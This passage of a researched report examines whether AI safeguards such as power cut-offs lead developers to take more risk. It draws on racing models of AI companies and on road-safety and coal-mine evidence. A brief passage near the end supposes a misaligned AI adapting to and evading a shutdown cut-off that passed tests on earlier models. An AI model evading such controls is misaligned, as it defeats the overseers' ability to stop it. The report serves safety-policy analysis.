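However, Trammell shows that a mistaken developer does not always respond more strongly to new safeguards. Suppose a developer always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has. It takes too much risk at every level of S, but more safety work still moves the chance of survival in the same direction as it would for a well-informed developer. The developer offsets more of a new safeguard's benefit when it exaggerates how much the safeguard improves on what was there before. For a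 physical barrier, the danger is an announcement, such as a new shutdown law or a successful test of a circuit breaker, that persuades people that much more has changed than actually has.

### Whether developers have any restraint to relax

Trammell expects an offset above 100% when the developer prefers life without the system to a catastrophe and safety concerns keep the system far less capable than the developer would otherwise make it. He does not claim that both conditions hold for AI today. He also notes that studies of safety measures usually find some benefit, partly because people take time to change their behaviour and the safeguard reduces risk as intended until they do.

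One reader objected that AI developers might not meet the second condition. If they are already going as fast as they can, fear of an accident is not holding them back, so a new safeguard would not speed them up and safety work is simply good. The reader thought that nobody was showing meaningful restraint at the time and that perhaps nobody ever would.

Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected the situation to change. Weak systems offer limited rewards and pose limited dangers, so safety concerns have little influence on what developers do with them. But if a system could create a utopia or kill everyone, its developer might hold back a great deal, and would have much to gain from a safeguard that made the developer feel able to proceed.

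Both could be right about different times. The objection is also awkward for people who want developers to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that several heads of American AI companies backed calls that September to slow the development of the most advanced systems. If they act on those statements, a trusted barrier could later weaken the restraint they create.

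The reader also argued that when several developers could each cause a catastrophe, the most optimistic is likely to press ahead first. Safety research that gives everyone a similar picture of the danger may therefore help even if it makes some developers less cautious. A physical barrier offers less of this benefit, because engineers who test a power cut-off might learn a great deal about the cut-off but nothing about the AI's goals.

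### Rivals with different amounts of knowledge

Trammell's developer fears only a catastrophe, but real developers also fear losing to each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two countries competing to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each country starts with limited knowledge and may learn more in each round. It can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both countries.

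A country that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use the technology without risk, so both countries have a reason to wait. Losing is bad, but less bad than a disaster. Stafford and colleagues use "enmity" to mean how bad losing is, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1 for each side.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one country begins ahead of the other. The crucial number is the chance that a country causes a disaster each time it uses the most powerful version it can build:

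- Above about 20%, both countries can settle on holding back. The leader waits, the laggard waits, and if the laggard catches up, they use the weaker, safer version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, they can still hold back while one is ahead, but if they draw level they use their most powerful versions.
- Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they can build at every stage.

A safety improvement that cut this chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Each use would be safer, but the countries would switch to much riskier versions. Once they are using those versions at every stage, further improvements reduce the overall risk. These results describe the safest outcome the two countries could settle on. The researchers found similar patterns with more than two countries, and in a variant where nobody ever reaches a perfectly safe level of knowledge.

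Stafford and colleagues distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard, which arises when someone else bears the loss from a decision. A barrier causes risk compensation by making harm less likely. A developer that bears only a tenth of the loss faces moral hazard even without a barrier. The two can reinforce each other, as they did for the developer that bore 30% of the loss.

In the model, greater enmity between rivals never lowers the overall risk and often raises it. But it also makes safety improvements more likely to help, because bitter rivals may already be using their most powerful technology, in which case the improvements can't lead them to use anything more powerful.

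Enmity also affects how a country behaves when it falls behind. A country that is behind but could still win by cutting corners may take risks it would avoid if it were level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence for this. Participants in a simplified AI race responded to their opponents' past choices and to their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment only measured how people played a game, and it does not show whether a last line of defence would have made them take more risks.

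### When a safeguard cannot lead to more risk

Robert Trager and colleagues developed a related model of AI competition, called the SPT model after the safety-performance tradeoff. Modeling Cooperation has published an interactive version. In the model, companies choose how much risk to accept in return for a more capable system. A safety breakthrough lets them build the same system with less risk, or a better system with the same risk. If they fear losing to a rival, they may choose the better system, which would cancel the entire safety improvement.

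A company eventually reaches what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where greater capability is too expensive to be practical. Safety improvements then always reduce risk, for the same reason as in Trammell's model once C reached its limit. Oddly, a safeguard may therefore be most useful to reckless companies, which are already at the boundary. Cautious companies have more room to respond by taking extra risk, so a small improvement may do little for them. The model leaves out the possibility that safety work could help researchers push the boundary outwards.

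Modeling Cooperation and Trammell disagree about how often safety work would do net harm. Trammell expects that it typically would when his two conditions hold. Modeling Cooperation considers net harm highly unlikely in practice, because in the SPT model it happens only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins.

The first of those assumptions matters a great deal for physical chokepoints. In Trammell's formula, a given amount of safety work stays useful however capable the AI becomes. A power cut-off would probably give less protection against a more capable system, which would be better at evading it. A developer that understood this would have less reason to respond to the cut-off by building a more capable system. If it instead expected the cut-off to work equally well against any AI, it would behave as Trammell's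 model predicts, but without the protection assumed in the model.

### Safeguards that make a race more attractive

Fudenberg and Koh study a race in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady speed and sets a threshold. While both firms stay at or below it, there is no risk. Once the leading firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

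The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan. They find that when the risk above the threshold is low, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. At intermediate risk, pacing and racing are both possible. When the risk is high, pacing is still possible but racing at full speed is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.

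In the simplest version of the model, the disaster rate λ is constant above the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, β the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's progress, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. Permanent pacing is possible only if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Racing throughout is an equilibrium only if λ is at most (1 − g)α.

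With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose λ is 1.2, so the firms can pace themselves and face no risk. A barrier that works exactly as well as everyone thinks then reduces λ by three quarters, to 0.3. Permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and if the firms race instead, their chance of disaster in each unit of time rises from zero to about 26%.

Fudenberg and Koh did not model a physical barrier, so this is an application of their formulas, not one of their findings. They did find that faster safety research has the opposite effect. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes possible again even when λ is 0.3. In this model, raising the capability that firms can reach safely is better than softening the consequences of exceeding it.

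Their result depends on a firm expecting that slowing down will prevent a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race without this reason for caution. A misaligned system would harm every player, whichever one built it, so they all race however large the catastrophe would be. If that is right, a barrier could not make them much more reckless, because fear of a catastrophe was not slowing them down.

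### How much of the danger each company counts

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of wanting to win from the effect of each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and services for customers. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy what every company has at stake. Each company counts only its own share of that extra danger when choosing how fast to go.

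In Gan's main example, the racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and then set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would choose that speed.

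The model is more informative about which incentives matter. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in the chance of catastrophe, and the companies' failure to count the whole danger accounts for the rest. These shares are averages over the two orders in which Gan could remove the two factors. If the racing companies face a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, competition accounts for only 44%. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would therefore help, but on these assumptions it would not stop them from racing.

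Requiring more safety work has a limited effect if companies can still choose how fast to develop AI. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54% even if every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, rather than the 5% in the main example. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord introduces safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. In the model, the audits could reduce risk through extra safety work, but they would not slow the race because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

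Other recent models also find that competition can matter more than danger in companies' decisions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the market is large enough, they race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead companies to deploy too early. But the paper also describes a reason to wait, since a company can learn from its rivals' experiments for free.

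Companies may also disagree about how hard safety is. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), a company that thinks safety is cheap believes it can spend less and still avoid a disaster. The same could happen if one company trusted a physical barrier more than its rivals did. It would see less need for other precautions, and its rivals would have to compete with a company that was not paying for them. The paper finds that giving cheaper computing power to a company that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually makes everyone safer, but giving it to one that is only somewhat more cautious often makes everyone less safe.

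### Reducing the offset

These models do not imply that people should avoid building safeguards. Trammell's own suggestions are mostly about choosing safeguards that developers will find hard to cancel out. (A separate argument, made in *AI Safety* (2024), is that safeguards may postpone failure until the AI is more powerful.)

One suggestion is to combine a safeguard with a limit on capability. In the table, a developer with no limit would respond to S = 8 by choosing C = 7, which leaves a 42% chance of survival. A limit of 3 would raise that chance to 69%, and a limit of 1 would raise it to 88%. A developer's own promise to stay within a limit may not last if its rivals keep advancing. Gan finds that when one company slows to the speed a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry achieves only part of the rule's reduction in risk.

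Trammell also recommends safeguards that developers can respond to only after a long delay, since everyone is safer in the meantime. A power cut-off may provide little delay if a company can factor it into its next release decision. Building a more capable system in response would take longer.

Another option is to concentrate on making less capable systems safer. This reduces the harm from systems that developers would have released anyway, while more dangerous systems look no safer than before and stay unreleased. Physical chokepoints may have this advantage because they should work best against systems that cannot yet evade them, but developers must know how the protection weakens as AI improves. Trammell also prefers safeguards whose benefits people underestimate, although developers have to know about most safeguards to use them. Model evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities,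 can also reduce risk by correcting developers who underestimate the danger.

To address the dangerous valley, Guest and colleagues suggest that governments license the riskiest systems, because a government might gain less than the developer from a release and care more about the people it could harm. They also recommend limiting how many organisations can deploy such systems, since a single reckless one can be enough to cause harm. Decision-makers need to be able to change or withdraw a system if they discover they have overestimated its safety. This is easier when customers access the model through the developer's own servers.

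In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress may build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if rivals see new capabilities soon enough. The disclosure rules in the energy proposals might help if rivals or a common regulator could see how much computing power each company was adding.

A regulator could also use physical infrastructure to impose the limit on capability that Trammell recommends. If the regulator keeps a power cut-off for emergencies, the developer may treat it as extra safety and build a more capable system. If the regulator instead restricts how much electricity or how many chips the developer can use for training, the developer has less room to increase capability in response. More efficient software would gradually weaken the restriction, so the regulator would have to keep tightening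 it.

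## What road safety research found

Researchers have to measure how often people respond to safeguards by taking more risk, because models of deployment can show only that a safeguard might backfire. They have measured this most often on the road, where accidents are common and governments keep records of them. These studies looked at drivers, cyclists and racers, so their findings apply to AI developers only by analogy.

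The idea of risk compensation predates the data on it. In *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006), a review of the research, Klara Vrolix quotes Gibson and Crooks, who argued in 1938 that better brakes would not make driving any safer. They thought a driver would soon learn that the car stops sooner and then leave the same relative margin as before.

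### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out how many lives these rules had saved.

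Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972. He fitted a statistical model to the years before the safety rules, using factors such as alcohol, speed, income and the number of young drivers, and used it to estimate how many people would have died in later years without the rules. He compared this estimate with the actual deaths, and the rules seemed to have made no difference. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes Peltzman as saying that he was most confident in this result. He also found that deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, and that accidents causing only property damage had increased.

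Peltzman explained this with a theory of rational choice. Drivers want safety, but they also want what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. A device that makes crashes less deadly makes intensity less dangerous, so drivers choose more of it. The theory doesn't predict whether they will give up a little of the extra safety, all of it, or so much that they end up less safe than before.

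The main weakness of the study is that nobody observed the drivers, so its conclusion depends entirely on the projected number of deaths without the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts 50,000 deaths without the rules, and 50,000 people die with the rules in place. The rules appear to have saved nobody. But if 55,000 people would really have died without them, the rules saved 5,000 lives, and the apparent change in driving is an error in the model.

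Other researchers soon disputed Peltzman's result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several studies had found large reductions in deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and allowed for more factors, including the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads and motorways. They found some riskier driving, but the benefits of the safety devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

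Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, concluded that the offset was large enough to matter, although their estimates were imprecise. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper about whether HIV prevention drugs encourage riskier sex, describes Peltzman's results as having since been proven erroneous. This is probably too strong, because later work undermined his claim that the offset was complete but did not show that drivers never compensate.

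### Wilde's fixed target

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a bolder claim, which he called risk homeostasis. He thought that people constantly compare the risk they feel with a target level they are willing to accept, and adjust their behaviour until the two match, as a thermostat does with temperature. In his account, if a new device makes the risk drivers feel fall below their target, they speed up or pay less attention until it rises back to that level.

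On this theory, the long-run offset is always about 100%, so only measures that change the target level of risk can save lives permanently. Wilde suggested rewarding people who drive safely or avoid crashes, and punishing those who don't.

The standard example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, then returned to their previous levels within a year. Supporters of the theory say that the unfamiliar roads felt more dangerous than drivers' target level of risk, so drivers were very careful until they got used to the change. But the same thing would have happened if drivers have no fixed target and take more care when they are confused.

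Vrolix reports two common objections to Wilde's theory. The first is that Wilde did not explain in detail how people set their target level of risk, and gave no way to measure it. Without a measurement, a supporter can explain almost any change in the accident rate by saying that the target must have changed. The second is that the theory describes the accident rate of a whole population, which makes it hard to apply to individual drivers.

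Evidence on seat belts also counts against risk homeostasis. In 1991 William Evans and John Graham studied belt laws across the 50 American states and estimated that the laws cut deaths among people in cars by about 8%. Safety engineers had predicted a similar effect, so Evans and Graham rejected the theory, although they found some signs of riskier driving.

The weaker claim, that people sometimes offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk, has much more support. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* tested it during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but concluded that the compensation was "at best partial". Vrolix also finds general agreement that road users adapt to some safety measures, even among people who reject Wilde's theory.

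Another theory in Vrolix's review comes closer to false reassurance. Klebelsberg distinguished how safe a road is from how safe it feels. Accidents can increase if a change improves the feeling of safety more than the actual safety. For example, engineers might clear the trees from a junction so that drivers can see further. If drivers then speed up more than the better view makes safe, the junction becomes more dangerous.

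### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts are a convenient test of risk compensation because they protect only the people wearing them. If belts make drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise.

Early studies often found evidence of risk compensation. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin found that after Britain's 1983 seat-belt law, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not blame the law for the increases, since other things might have changed at the same time.

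Cohen and Einav used a stronger design in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They collected figures on seat belt use and traffic deaths for every American state from 1983 to 1997. Almost all the states introduced belt laws in different years during this period, so Cohen and Einav could compare states while allowing for national trends and permanent differences between states.

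Cohen and Einav also dealt with a problem that earlier researchers had missed. People are more likely to wear a belt when they think they are in danger, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts save lives and nobody drives worse. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at changes in belt use caused by the laws. They found fewer deaths among people in cars and no significant change among other road users. Without this correction, they could reproduce some of the earlier results that seemed to show compensation. They suspect the same problem explains why Risa, who studied Norway, found more injuries where belt use was higher, which at face value would be an offset above 100%.

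Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. Drivers compensating in ways that harmed only people in cars could explain some of this gap. But the government's estimate may have been too high, or the last people to start wearing belts may have differed from the rest.

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5 to 9%. The reduction was still about 8% four or more years later, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed target for risk. The main results again showed no effect on pedestrians and cyclists. But when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to states with larger populations, stricter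 enforcement was associated with more deaths among other road users in three of four versions of the analysis, so a small amount of compensation is still possible.

Some drivers do seem to take more risks when they wear a seat belt. In an experiment by Frederick Streff and Scott Geller, people drove go-karts around a track with and without a belt. Those who started without a belt drove faster after putting one on. In the Netherlands, Wiel Janssen observed drivers on a 105-kilometre motorway route and found that people who didn't usually wear a belt drove faster when they had to wear one. In his follow-up study, new wearers still drove faster and were more inclined to follow other cars closely. Experiments like these may detect changes in driving too small to show up in national death figures.

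### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They worked well on test tracks, but the results on real roads were disappointing.

The best-known test took place in Munich in the 1980s, when K. M. Aschenbrenner and B. Biehl studied a fleet of taxis. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, and the rest were otherwise identical. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports that the researchers assigned drivers to the two kinds of taxi at random. Without random assignment, cautious people might have chosen the safer cars. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986.

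The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference could have been due to chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of data, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl found six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do.

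If the brakes would otherwise have prevented accidents, changes in driving offset about 100% of that benefit. This is stronger evidence than Peltzman's because the researchers assigned the brakes at random and observed the driving directly. But the drivers were all professionals at one taxi company in one city, and they gained by finishing each trip sooner.

*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), by Fridulv Sagberg and colleagues, found a similar pattern among Oslo taxis filmed on the road to the airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 kilometres an hour. The researchers did not assign the brakes at random, however, so bolder drivers might have been more likely to have them.

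The accident statistics are harder to interpret, because a safeguard can fail to reduce accidents even if nobody compensates for it. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, reported that an apparent rise in single-car crashes almost completely offset the benefits of anti-lock brakes. Leonard Evans and Peter Gerrish studied crashes between two vehicles in five states. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The second effect could occur without riskier driving, since a car that stops quickly gives the driver behind less time to react.

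Drivers may also have used the brakes badly. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that women whose cars had anti-lock brakes reported more accidents than women whose cars did not, but the number fell as their knowledge of the brakes improved. This suggests that poor understanding, rather than risk compensation, caused some of the disappointing results.

### Airbags and the limits of small samples

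Most research on cars compares whole states or countries, so it can't show which drivers bought the safer cars. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, instead surveyed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State and matched them to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. During this period, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with anti-lock brakes.

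Winston and colleagues found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy both devices. After allowing for this, they found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

The data do not support such a firm conclusion. The researchers did not measure how fast anyone drove, but inferred that trips were faster from the lack of a safety benefit. Only 16 accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. Airbags reduced the risk of such an accident by an estimated 20% or so, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The true effect could plausibly have been anything from about a 69% reduction to about a 29% increase.

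The size of the offset also depends on what engineers expected. Winston and colleagues compared their estimate of 20% with an official prediction of up to 40%, which implies an offset of about 50%. But elsewhere in the paper, they say official estimates put the reduction in injuries at 20%, and that the 40% figure applies only to deaths. If 20% is the right comparison, there was no offset.

In 1995 Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner found from insurance data that injury claims rose after manufacturers added airbags to their cars. They concluded that people were driving those cars more aggressively. Hoffer and David Harless later questioned this result because the data included rental cars.

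### Racing drivers and cyclists

The strongest evidence for large offsets comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes did not change the number of driver casualties, an offset of about 100%.

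Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit reported in 2007 that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, also drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. In 2010 Adam Pope and Robert Tollison studied the head and neck restraints that NASCAR made compulsory in 2001, and found that accidents increased afterwards. But no driver died in a race in NASCAR's top series in the two decades after the rule, although NASCAR made other safety improvements during that time. Trammell argues that racers compensate more than ordinary drivers because they have more to gain from extra speed.

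By contrast, there is little evidence that cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. A 2019 systematic review by Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 23 studies of the question. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a study of Israeli police records, cites a meta-analysis that also found limited evidence of harmful effects. The paper mentions exceptions, including a study in which men cycled faster with a helmet and women did not.

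People who choose to wear helmets may be more careful to begin with, which could hide some risk compensation. Gamble and Walker (2016) avoided this problem with an experiment, reported in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*. They asked people to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task, even though they thought they were just wearing an eye tracker. The helmet could not have protected them from anything in the task, so this isn't quite risk compensation. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people unconsciously think about safety. If so, a safeguard could make people bolder about unrelated decisions, but a laboratory task is weak evidence for decisions that take a company months.

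### Drivers as the backup

In a partly automated car, the safeguard is the driver rather than a device, and the driver has to take over when the machine fails. The earliest studies looked at adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. In a 1995 simulator study by Lena Nilsson, drivers approached a queue of stationary cars that the system could not detect. Those using the system braked too late and crashed more often than those driving without it, although the researchers had told them its limits. In another simulator study, by Neville Stanton and colleagues, four of twelve drivers hit the car in front when the system failed.

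In 2004, Christina Rudin-Brown and Heather Parker moved the test to a real track, where they asked 18 drivers to press the brake whenever the car in front showed its brake lights. With cruise control on, the drivers responded within a safe time about a third less often. The effect was strongest among drivers who enjoyed thrills.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, has studied newer systems. In 2021 it reported on 40 drivers who used cars with adaptive cruise control, some of which could also steer to stay in their lane. Over four weeks, the drivers were 24% more likely to break the speed limit on motorways when the systems were on. In a smaller trial, drivers using a system that could steer were more than twice as likely after a month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or looking at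 a phone. In 2024 the institute found little evidence that partial automation was preventing crashes.

Speeding with the system on is ordinary risk compensation. Inattention is a harder problem because it weakens the safeguard itself, and people watching for a rogue AI could become inattentive in the same way.

### Comparing the offsets

These studies measured different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

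| Safeguard | Evidence | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| US car standards | Peltzman | About 100% |
| US car standards | Crandall and Graham | Partial |
| US car standards | Garbacz | Little or none |
| US seat-belt laws | Cohen and Einav; Anderson and colleagues | None in the main results |
| Seat-belt use in Norway | Risa | Above 100%, but probably biased |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | Aschenbrenner and Biehl | About 100%, if the brakes would otherwise have prevented accidents |
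| Airbags in Washington State | Winston and colleagues | Between 0% and 50%, but very uncertain |
| Formula One safety changes | *Estimating the Offsetting Effects* | About 100% |
| Bicycle helmets | Esmaeilikia and colleagues | None in most studies |

The offset clearly varies from one safeguard to another, which counts against both Wilde's theory and the view that people never compensate. Claims of more than 100% are uncommon and rest on weak evidence. The best-designed studies found offsets ranging from none for seat-belt laws to about 100% for the taxis.

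### When people compensate

In a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund proposed four conditions to explain this variation. People are likely to compensate for a safeguard only if:

- they notice it
- it affects them, physically or in how safe they feel
- they have a motive to change their behaviour
- they are free to change it.

Anti-lock brakes met all four conditions for the Munich taxi drivers. The drivers could feel the brakes working, they knew the car would stop more reliably, they could finish more trips by driving faster, and nobody in the car was likely to stop them. Racing drivers have an even stronger motive because a little more speed can win the race.

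Airbags usually fail the first two conditions, because a driver doesn't see or feel an airbag until there is a crash. Sagberg and colleagues concluded that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents, such as anti-lock brakes, than for devices that make accidents less harmful. Seat belts are easy to notice, but they don't help anyone drive faster. Most cyclists have little to gain from riding more dangerously.

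The conditions also make Peltzman's original result harder to believe. Drivers are unlikely to know that the steering column absorbs energy in a crash, let alone drive faster because of it. They may have heard that new cars were safer in general, but that seems too vague to change their driving enough to cancel the whole benefit.

Bjoernskau argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that drivers need both a motive to compensate and a way to do it. A driver stuck in traffic can't use better brakes to go faster. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik adds that people compensate more if they were already guarding against the danger. Drivers who slow down because a road is narrow will probably speed up after it is widened. Trammell's argument about AI is similar, since a developer can relax only if fear of an accident had been holding it back.

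### Applying the conditions to AI developers

Nobody has tested Hedlund's conditions on AI developers, but they suggest when a physical chokepoint might make developers less careful.

The first condition is doubtful. AI has always depended on human labour, so developers never went from lacking this protection to having it, which might have changed their behaviour. Most of their staff probably never think about the factories that make electrical transformers. A new emergency cut-off would be much easier to notice, especially if the government announced it or the company held regular drills.

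The second condition depends on how the company makes decisions. If a company relies on a power cut in its written risk assessment, the chokepoint affects the decision even though nobody has felt it work. Developers might ignore the chokepoint if they behaved like drivers, who respond mostly to how the car feels, because a chokepoint, like an airbag, does nothing until something has gone wrong.

The third condition is the easiest to meet. A more capable model can bring in customers and keep the company ahead of its rivals, so developers, like racing drivers and unlike people cycling to work, can gain from taking more risk.

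Whether developers are free to change their behaviour depends on the rules. A developer that chooses when to release its models can respond to a cut-off by releasing one sooner. If a regulator requires the same tests with or without the cut-off, the developer has less room to compensate, but it might still cut back on safety work that the tests do not measure.

On this analysis, compensation is most likely when a company facing strong competition and few rules cites a visible cut-off in its risk assessment, and least likely when the barrier is a background fact about the economy that nobody uses to justify a decision. These predictions rest on an analogy with road safety, and AI developers are companies rather than individuals, which may change how they respond.

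### Where the analogy fails

Drivers bear much of the risk they create. A taxi driver who follows too closely may be injured or lose his job, which limits how much risk he will take. An AI developer would bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe, so trust in a physical safeguard might lead it to accept more risk than a driver would, provided it was being cautious to begin with.

Drivers also get frequent feedback. They brake many times on every trip, and if they misjudge the brakes, a near miss may teach them to slow down. An AI developer might go for years without needing to cut the power in an emergency, so a mistaken belief about the cut-off could go uncorrected. Drills would provide some feedback, but only about whether the equipment and staff work when nobody is trying to stop them.

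The lack of accidents would also make the offset difficult to measure. Winston and colleagues had 6,234 annual records of individual drivers but could not determine whether people had compensated for airbags, because so few of the drivers had serious accidents. Researchers can't wait for enough AI catastrophes to measure the offset directly, so they would have to study decisions, for example by checking whether companies shorten their safety tests after a successful shutdown drill.

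Finally, drivers face no adversary. Ice does not change in response to anti-lock brakes, so tests this winter are a good guide to how the brakes will work next winter. A misaligned AI could adapt to a cut-off, so a developer might see the cut-off pass every test on its current model, release a more capable model because of those results, and discover too late that they no longer applied.

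## What industrial safety research found

A driver who misjudges a safeguard is often the one who gets hurt. In a mine or on an oil rig, the decision to rely on a safeguard may be made by a manager who is nowhere near the accident, or by several departments that each see only part of the danger. AI developers are more like these organisations than like drivers. But the evidence about organisations is weaker, because researchers can't assign safeguards to oil rigs at random. Most of it comes from historical records, accident investigations and models.

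### The miners' safety lamp

Coal miners once worked by the light of candles, which could ignite firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal. In 1815 Humphry Davy and George Stephenson separately invented safer lamps, and miners began using them the following year. Davy surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze, which let air in but absorbed so much heat that the flame could not spread to the gas outside. Adams explains in *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp* that the lamp also warned miners of methane, because the colour and shape of the flame showed how much was in the air.

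Explosions kept killing miners after mines adopted the safety lamp, and the lamp became a standard example of a safety device that backfired. On this account, mine owners used it to open seams that had been too gassy to work by candlelight, and the extra danger outweighed the protection.

There is good evidence that owners did open gassier seams. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that they had used the lamp to work seams they had previously avoided because of gas. That year, an explosion at Wallsend colliery killed 102 people in a seam that the colliery's manager, John Buddle, said miners could work only with Davy lamps.

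Owners may have cut back on other precautions too. According to Wikipedia's article on the Davy lamp, a committee concluded in 1852 that better ventilation was the best way to prevent explosions, and that mines had neglected it because they relied too much on the lamp. Davy wrote in *On the Safety Lamp for Preventing Explosions in Mines* that miners' confidence in the lamp had grown over time, though as its inventor he was not a neutral witness.

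The evidence that the lamp raised the number of deaths is much weaker. The 1835 committee counted 447 deaths in the mines of Northumberland and Durham in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it, a rise of 20%. But the committee also said that the mines were producing far more coal. If production rose by more than 20%, deaths per ton fell. The counts are probably incomplete, since owners did not have to report deaths to the government until 1850.

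Deaths were also rising before the safety lamp was introduced. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015) describes an exponential increase in deaths from explosions in the first years of the nineteenth century. The Pitt Rivers Museum dates the rise in explosions to the late eighteenth century, when miners were digging deeper seams. Some of the deaths that followed the lamp's introduction might therefore have happened without it.

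Other accidents may have happened because the Davy lamp did not work well. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions* reported that the gauze in some lamps became red hot and set off the gas. The gauze also rusted quickly in damp mines, according to Grace's Guide, a history of British industry. Stephenson's lamp was brighter and popular with the miners, but owners preferred Davy's because it was simpler and cheaper.

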